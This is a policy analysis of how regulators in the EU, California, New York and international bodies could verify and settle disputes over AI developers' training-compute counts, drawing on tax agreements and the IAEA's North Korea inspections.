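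Advance pricing agreements take years to negotiate. The median in 2025 was 41.6 months, and 45.9 months for a company's first agreement. Most involve a second country, which adds to the delay. Staffing also affects the pace. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026) reports that the IRS programme shrank from 126 people to 108 in a year, while the number of completed agreements fell from 142 to 110. At the end of the year 622 applications were pending, more than five years' work at 110 a year.

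Coca-Cola's dispute with the IRS shows that a method agreed in a settlement can be challenged when it is used for later years. To settle an audit of 1987 to 1995, the two sides agreed on a formula for the profits of the foreign affiliates that make Coca-Cola's drink concentrate. Bloomberg Tax's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?* explains that each affiliate would earn 10% on its sales to bottlers and split any further profit equally with Coca-Cola. The company kept using the formula, and the IRS did not challenge it for a decade. The IRS then applied a different method to 2007 through 2009 and moved about $9 billion of income to the United States.

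Coca-Cola called this a "classic bait and switch". The government replied that the settlement covered only the years up to 1995, according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up*. It said that for later years the settlement promised relief from penalties but not from the tax itself. The Tax Court sided with the IRS in 2020, and an appeals court heard the case in June 2026. Coca-Cola has paid $6 billion in tax and interest and could owe another $14 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026). An advance agreement on compute should state clearly when it ends and what protection, if any, continues afterwards.

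### What an agreement on counting compute would contain

Of the four devices, the advance agreement has the most to offer AI regulation. It puts the argument about method at a time when neither side knows whom the answer will favour. The Commission's guidelines already settle questions common to all developers, such as whether recomputation counts. An agreement would apply those rules to one developer's machines and records. For the developer in the invented case, it might read as follows:

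| Term | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Coverage | All models that the developer trains at the listed sites over the next two years |
| Method | A detailed formula that includes attention, checked by measuring a few training steps |
| Cross-check | Hardware utilisation, with a fixed definition and a named monitoring tool |
| Unclear items | Work repeated after crashes does not count; discarded samples of private synthetic data do |
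| Records | Training settings, job records and selected checkpoints, with a daily hash to the AI Office |
| Early warning | The developer tells the AI Office when its running count reaches 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Critical assumptions | A dense model, 16-bit arithmetic, no other sites, and at most 10% of compute spent on generating text |
| Effect | No fine for a wrong total if the developer followed the method honestly; no protection from designation |

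Under these terms, the log's higher total would have surprised nobody. The declaration would already have included attention, and both sides would have expected recomputation to add to it, leaving only a small remainder to explain from the job records. The early warning matters because a developer below the threshold otherwise has no duty to report its count.

The developer's authorised representative would sign the agreement for the company, and the Commission would sign for the EU because the AI Office cannot take formal decisions in its own name. The developer's cloud provider should sign too. The Commission cannot use Article 91 to compel the provider to produce a customer's job records, but the provider could promise to keep them and to show them to outside experts in a dispute. It would have a commercial reason to agree if customers began asking for this. A developer that owns its data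 centres has no cloud provider to sign, so an independent auditor would have to check the developer's monitoring tools and hold copies of the hashes.

Suppose that halfway through the two years the developer plans a large round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating the answers would take 20% of all compute, twice what the agreement assumed. The developer would have to tell the AI Office before starting, and the two sides would add a rule for the new work. Until they agreed on one, every operation of the new kind would count. This default would give the developer a reason to raise the matter early. Work already done would still be counted under the old rule, and the final total would be the sum of the two parts.

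Without that last provision, the Commission could do what the IRS did to Coca-Cola and change the method after a developer had planned its training around it. The Commission would still need to be able to correct a serious mistake in the method for future work.

Developers could not wait 41.6 months for an agreement. To save time, the AI Office could publish a model agreement, as the IRS does, and negotiate only the departures from it. The IRS completed about one agreement per staff member in 2025. At that rate, ten agreements a year would occupy ten people, a heavy load for an office whose evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026. Agreements on compute should be quicker because they would usually involve no foreign government and less economic theory, but nobody has tried to negotiate one.

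The scheme would do little about deliberate concealment. A developer with a secret second site would either not apply or leave the site off the list. If it left the site off, it would at least have signed a false statement, which would make intent much easier to prove if the site were later discovered. The AI Office could also send more of its information requests to developers that are close to the threshold and have no agreement.

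### Secrecy and capture

In 1999, the US Congress made advance pricing agreements confidential and required the IRS to publish yearly statistics on them instead. The statistics show how many agreements covered wholesalers, but outsiders cannot check whether two wholesalers got the same terms. If the AI Office confidentially accepted one developer's generous method for dividing a shared cluster's compute, the developer's competitors would not know to ask for the same.

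A government that has approved a company's tax method may come to defend it as its own. In 2016, the European Commission found that two Irish tax rulings had let Apple pay far too little tax, and it ordered Ireland to recover about €13 billion. Ireland challenged the order in court, even though it would receive the money, and the Court of Justice upheld the order in 2024. An office that hopes to keep large AI developers cooperative would be similarly tempted to defend methods it had approved. But the suspicion that an approval was too lenient can also be unfounded, or at least unproven. In 2022, the Court annulled a similar decision about Luxembourg's advance agreement with Fiat because the Commission had judged the agreement against the wrong rules.

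The tax arbitration directive offers a partial remedy. If the parties do not consent to publishing a decision in full, the authorities must publish an abstract with the subject, the industry, the outcome and the method of arbitration. The company has 60 days to object to revealing a trade secret. An abstract of a compute agreement could include the rule that work repeated after crashes does not count, but leave out how often the developer's chips crash. Any interpretation the AI Office accepts for one developer should then apply to all. Officials who did not negotiate the agreement should decide whether to renew it, perhaps with help from the scientific panel.

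Large companies would still benefit most, because they can afford the specialists. A standard form would narrow that advantage, but a start-up about to train its first model near 10^25 FLOP would probably also need direct help from the AI Office.

### Whether the AI Act leaves room for it

The two sides cannot use binding commitments under Article 93 for such an agreement, because only providers of models with systemic risk can offer them, and only to reduce that risk. A structured dialogue is more promising. Nothing prevents the two sides from discussing a counting method there and writing down what they agree, but the Act gives the resulting document no legal force.

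A written assurance from the Commission about how to count training compute would give a developer some protection. EU courts protect companies that relied on precise and consistent assurances from an authority with the power to give them, as long as the assurances were lawful. In Schenker, the 2013 cartel case, the companies could not rely on a national authority's view of their conduct, partly because that authority had no power to declare that they had not infringed EU law. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so its assurance would be a stronger defence. At the least, the Commission would struggle to call a developer negligent for using a method its own officials had approved. The assurance would not protect the developer from designation, because the Commission cannot change by letter what Article 51 counts as training.

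Guidance letters like those the Commission publishes in competition law would be better than a private understanding. These letters answer companies' questions about new and unresolved points. They do not bind the courts, but everyone can read them. Without amending the Act, the Commission could announce a similar practice for compute in its guidelines and add that it will not normally seek a fine from a developer that followed its letter. It would take a contract to make the cloud company's promises enforceable and legislation to make the agreed method binding on the Commission.

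## Who would decide outside the European Union

The Commission's approval of a counting method does not bind anyone in the United States, where most of the largest AI developers have their headquarters. California and New York have their own compute thresholds, and the attorney general of either state would usually have to prove a disputed figure in court. Nobody has the job of settling such disputes between countries, because no treaty limits training compute.

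### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law does not mention recomputation, synthetic data or a margin of error, so a court would have to decide how to treat them. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute, so its budgets and chip reservations could matter as much as its training logs in a dispute.

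SB 53 does not require developers to report a compute figure. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments. A company that publishes nothing implies that its models are below the compute threshold, but it never has to state this in writing or explain how it counted the compute.

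A wrong compute count would be hard to punish as a false statement under California's SB 53. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A wrong FLOP total does not obviously fall under either rule. It might if a company's framework promised new safety tests whenever training compute doubled, and the company understated its compute to avoid them. Even then, the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A California State Assembly analysis lists that exemption among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general would have an easier case against a large developer over the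 threshold that had not published the required documents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same threshold as California's law and nearly the same ban on false statements. It also creates a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with it and renew the statement at least every two years. The statement covers ownership, contact details and "all the information required by the office", so the office could add a question about training compute.

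| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Compute figure to report | None | None so far, but the office may ask for one |
| Who can act against a large developer | The attorney general | The attorney general, or the office over a disclosure statement |
| Who finds the facts | A court | A court, or the office after a hearing |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day over a disclosure statement |

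In New York, the daily charge applies until the developer corrects the false information. The good-faith exemption does not cover the disclosure statement, but a developer that made an honest mistake could stop the charge by correcting it. A developer that refused to make the correction for a year would owe $365,000, while in the EU a developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million.

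### Proving a count in court

Developers do not have to file a compute figure in California, so the attorney general would probably learn of a discrepancy from an employee. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report violations, but only if they are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. That may exclude the engineer who runs the training cluster, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

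The attorney general would then have to sue and prove that the model more likely than not exceeded the threshold, the ordinary standard in civil cases. In principle, a 55% chance would be enough even for a penalty, whereas in the EU it would not.

American civil procedure also lets both sides demand evidence before trial, a right known as discovery. California's attorney general could use it to obtain much of what the AI Office cannot. The state's lawyers could question the developer's engineers under oath, ask to inspect its premises and subpoena a cloud company's logs. They could also ask why the developer left a second training run out of its records. The Orkem judgment bars the Commission from compelling an answer to that question, but companies have no privilege against self-incrimination in American law.

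Discovery would also help the developer, who could demand the state's logs and question the state's expert before trial. The developer would usually have several months to do this, compared with as little as 21 days to reply in the EU procedure.

A judge can restrict sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts before trial, much as the EU's terms of disclosure do. But the trial is normally public, and California courts seal evidence only if the need for secrecy overrides the public's right to see it. A developer might well settle to keep experts from discussing its token counts and utilisation in open court. A cloud company whose log was the main exhibit would also worry about public disclosure, but it would have no say in the settlement.

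SB 53 does not specify whether a judge or a jury decides the facts. In Nationwide Biweekly (2020), the California Supreme Court held that judges decide civil penalty cases under two of the state's consumer protection laws. The court relied on the particular character of those laws, so the question remains open for SB 53.

A court case over a compute count near the 10^26 threshold is unlikely, at least at first, because experts could easily cost the state more than the $1 million it could recover for one violation. The attorney general would do better to pursue a developer whose model was so far over the threshold that correcting an error in utilisation would not bring it under.

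### Federal law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, as O'Gara and colleagues note. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No general federal duty to report training compute has replaced it.

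In September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, and could require auditors to check compute records. But an auditor hired by the developer can only report what it finds, and cannot decide a dispute between the developer and the state. Its working papers might be more useful than its opinion, since a state attorney general could subpoena them.

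No bill before Congress appears to specify who would verify a disputed compute figure. The closest is perhaps the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the department demand information about their training. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. A federal law could displace the state procedures, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

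California may address verification sooner. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider "external verifiability", meaning whether people other than the developer can check that a model is covered. The law does not specify what records such a check would need, so the department will have to consider that question if it takes verifiability seriously.

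### Proposals for agreements between states

Researchers have written far more about how states could detect a false compute declaration than about who would rule on it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements. They divide such an agreement into rules, an institution that enforces the rules and resolves disputes, and technical checks. They analyse only the technical checks and exclude proposals that discuss institutional design, so their review does not show that nobody has considered who would rule on disputes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another broad survey, also leaves out enforcement.

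Disputes between states could be even harder to settle than those between a regulator and a company, because one state may deny that the machines in dispute exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million untraced chips are 750 times as many as in the invented case.

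Baker and colleagues suggest that when the evidence is ambiguous, the verifier could first ask for clarification and then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely. If doubts remained, it could ask for more intrusive access and, in extreme cases, demand that the other side switch off its chips during the investigation. The enforcing states could also impose part of a penalty, so that nobody could hide a serious violation behind a series of ambiguous ones. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation or as a violation in its own right. The AI Act already treats incomplete answers to information requests as violations in their own right.

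The most specific procedure is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A dispute would go through these steps:

1. A state notifies the state it suspects, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain within five days.
2. If the explanation is not enough, the first state can take the matter to an Executive Council. The Council can ask a technical body to gather documents and hold closed sessions with experts.
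3. The Council can order a "challenge inspection" by consensus. The inspected state must grant access within 24 hours, and both states must approve the inspectors.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which may include military strikes.

The draft borrows much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but allows five days for an explanation instead of ten. Five days would be enough to find an arithmetic mistake, but probably not to repeat part of a training run. Under the consensus rule, a suspected state with a seat on the Council could block an inspection. The Council's decision also might not settle the dispute in practice. The United States and China would each receive all the technical body's information and make their own assessments, so the same training run could end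 up with three different totals.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats data centre inspections as a long-term goal. It notes that nuclear inspectors did not have their model agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after their agency was founded. It also notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. AI developers could object to outside inspection of their training runs for the same reason.

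### North Korea's plutonium declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, offers a working model. Under its standard agreement, a state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency verifies that the state has not diverted any to weapons. Like an AI developer, the state writes the declaration and controls the sites.

In 1992, North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspections began that June. By July the inspectors had found discrepancies. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent fuel in a single campaign. But the plutonium it presented did not match the history of the fuel it said it had used, according to an IAEA report. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that the agency's analysis suggested the country had more plutonium than it had declared.

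The IAEA noted that states often make mistakes in their reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up, so it did not immediately treat the discrepancies as cheating. Months of questions resolved some minor points but not the major ones. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA's Director General formally requested more information and access to two sites that might hold nuclear waste. This was a request for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits to declared sites. North Korea offered to continue talking but refused access, saying the buildings were military installations, according to a United Nations chronology.

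The decision then passed from the inspectors to the Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. The Board called on North Korea to cooperate, and on 12 March the country announced that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance.

| Stage | North Korea | Nearest EU equivalent in a compute dispute |
|---|---|---|
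| Inspectors find an inconsistency | July 1992 | The AI Office finds that a log contradicts a declaration |
| The state explains | July 1992 to February 1993 | Structured dialogue and information requests |
| The agency requests a special inspection | 9 February 1993 | None; access to the model under Article 92 comes closest |
| The Board decides | 1 April 1993 | The Commission adopts a decision |
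| The Security Council responds | 11 May 1993 | None; the Commission can impose the fine itself |

The inspectors could analyse plutonium and waste, which gave them physical evidence to compare with North Korea's records. The AI Office usually lacks such evidence.

### "Unable to verify" as a third verdict

The title of the IAEA's *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* separately lists the Board's findings that North Korea had not complied with its agreement and that the agency could not verify that the country had not diverted nuclear material. The IAEA explains that paragraph 19 of the standard agreement allows the Board to tell member states and the Security Council that the agency cannot verify this, just as it would report suspected non-compliance. The Board does not have to prove that the state diverted anything, and the reason the agency cannot verify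 may be purely technical.

The EU procedure has no such verdict. The Commission either designates a model or does not, and either fines the provider or closes the case. If it designated the model in the hypothetical case because the developer had lost its training settings, the official record would show the model as over the threshold even though nobody would know whether it was.

A finding of "unable to verify" would be more accurate, and could carry lighter duties than a designation. The developer might have to keep raw logs for its next model and let an outside expert measure a few training steps during the run.

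Developers might prefer this verdict to a designation, which would give them a reason to lose their records. The finding could also last for years, as it did in North Korea's case, where the IAEA reported about a decade later that it still could not verify the 1992 declaration. The EU could limit both problems by putting a deadline on the finding. If the developer produced no better evidence within six months, for example, the Commission would treat the model as over the threshold. The new verdict would make sense only for designations, because in a case about a fine the developer already gets the benefit of the doubt.

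### One training run with two correct totals

Two authorities can also disagree when nobody doubts the records. Suppose the developer in the invented case trains a larger model, with 300 billion parameters, on 50 trillion tokens, and uses ten times as much compute for every part of the work. New York's office asks for the total on its disclosure form.

| Work | FLOP | EU guidelines | New York law, read literally |
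|---|---|---|---|
| Operations that training required | 9.0 × 10^25 | Count | Count |
| Recomputation | 3.0 × 10^25 | Does not count | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 9.6 × 10^24 | Count | Unclear |
| Total | 1.296 × 10^26 | 9.96 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26, or 1.296 × 10^26 with synthetic data |

The developer honestly reports 1.0 × 10^26 operations to the AI Office, rounded to two significant digits, and 1.2 × 10^26 to New York. The difference doesn't affect the model's status in the EU, because both totals are far above 10^25. But New York's law would not cover the model if the EU's count applied. The developer could cite the Commission's guidelines in a New York court, but the state's law refers to the computing power used in training, and the chips did perform the repeated operations.

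Neither authority has automatic access to the other's file. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the Commission has announced none with New York or California. The RAISE Act lets New York's office pass incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", but that provision does not mention disclosure statements. California's equivalent lists only state and federal bodies as recipients. No procedure like the one in tax treaties requires the two authorities to reconcile their totals.

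Authorities in the European Union and the United States can each ask the developer for its own copies of what it filed with the other. The Commission could use Article 91 to request the figure given to New York and the calculation behind it. An American attorney general could use discovery to demand the developer's notification to the AI Office. Anything that became public at a trial would be available to both.

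The Commission might also get help from American courts. A federal statute, section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, allows them to order people and companies in the United States to produce evidence for foreign proceedings. In Intel v. AMD (2004), the Supreme Court held that these could include a Commission competition investigation. The Commission could use the statute to seek a cloud company's logs, which it cannot demand under Article 91. But the judge has discretion, and might refuse because the EU chose not to give the Commission that power. In Intel's case, the lower court eventually refused AMD's request, and the Commission had said it did not want the documents.

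If either authority obtains the other's figure, it should add or subtract the compute used for recomputation and synthetic data before treating a mismatch as evidence of a false declaration. It needs the separate amounts to do this. The developer can provide them by sending both authorities the same itemised table and marking which rows each authority counts.
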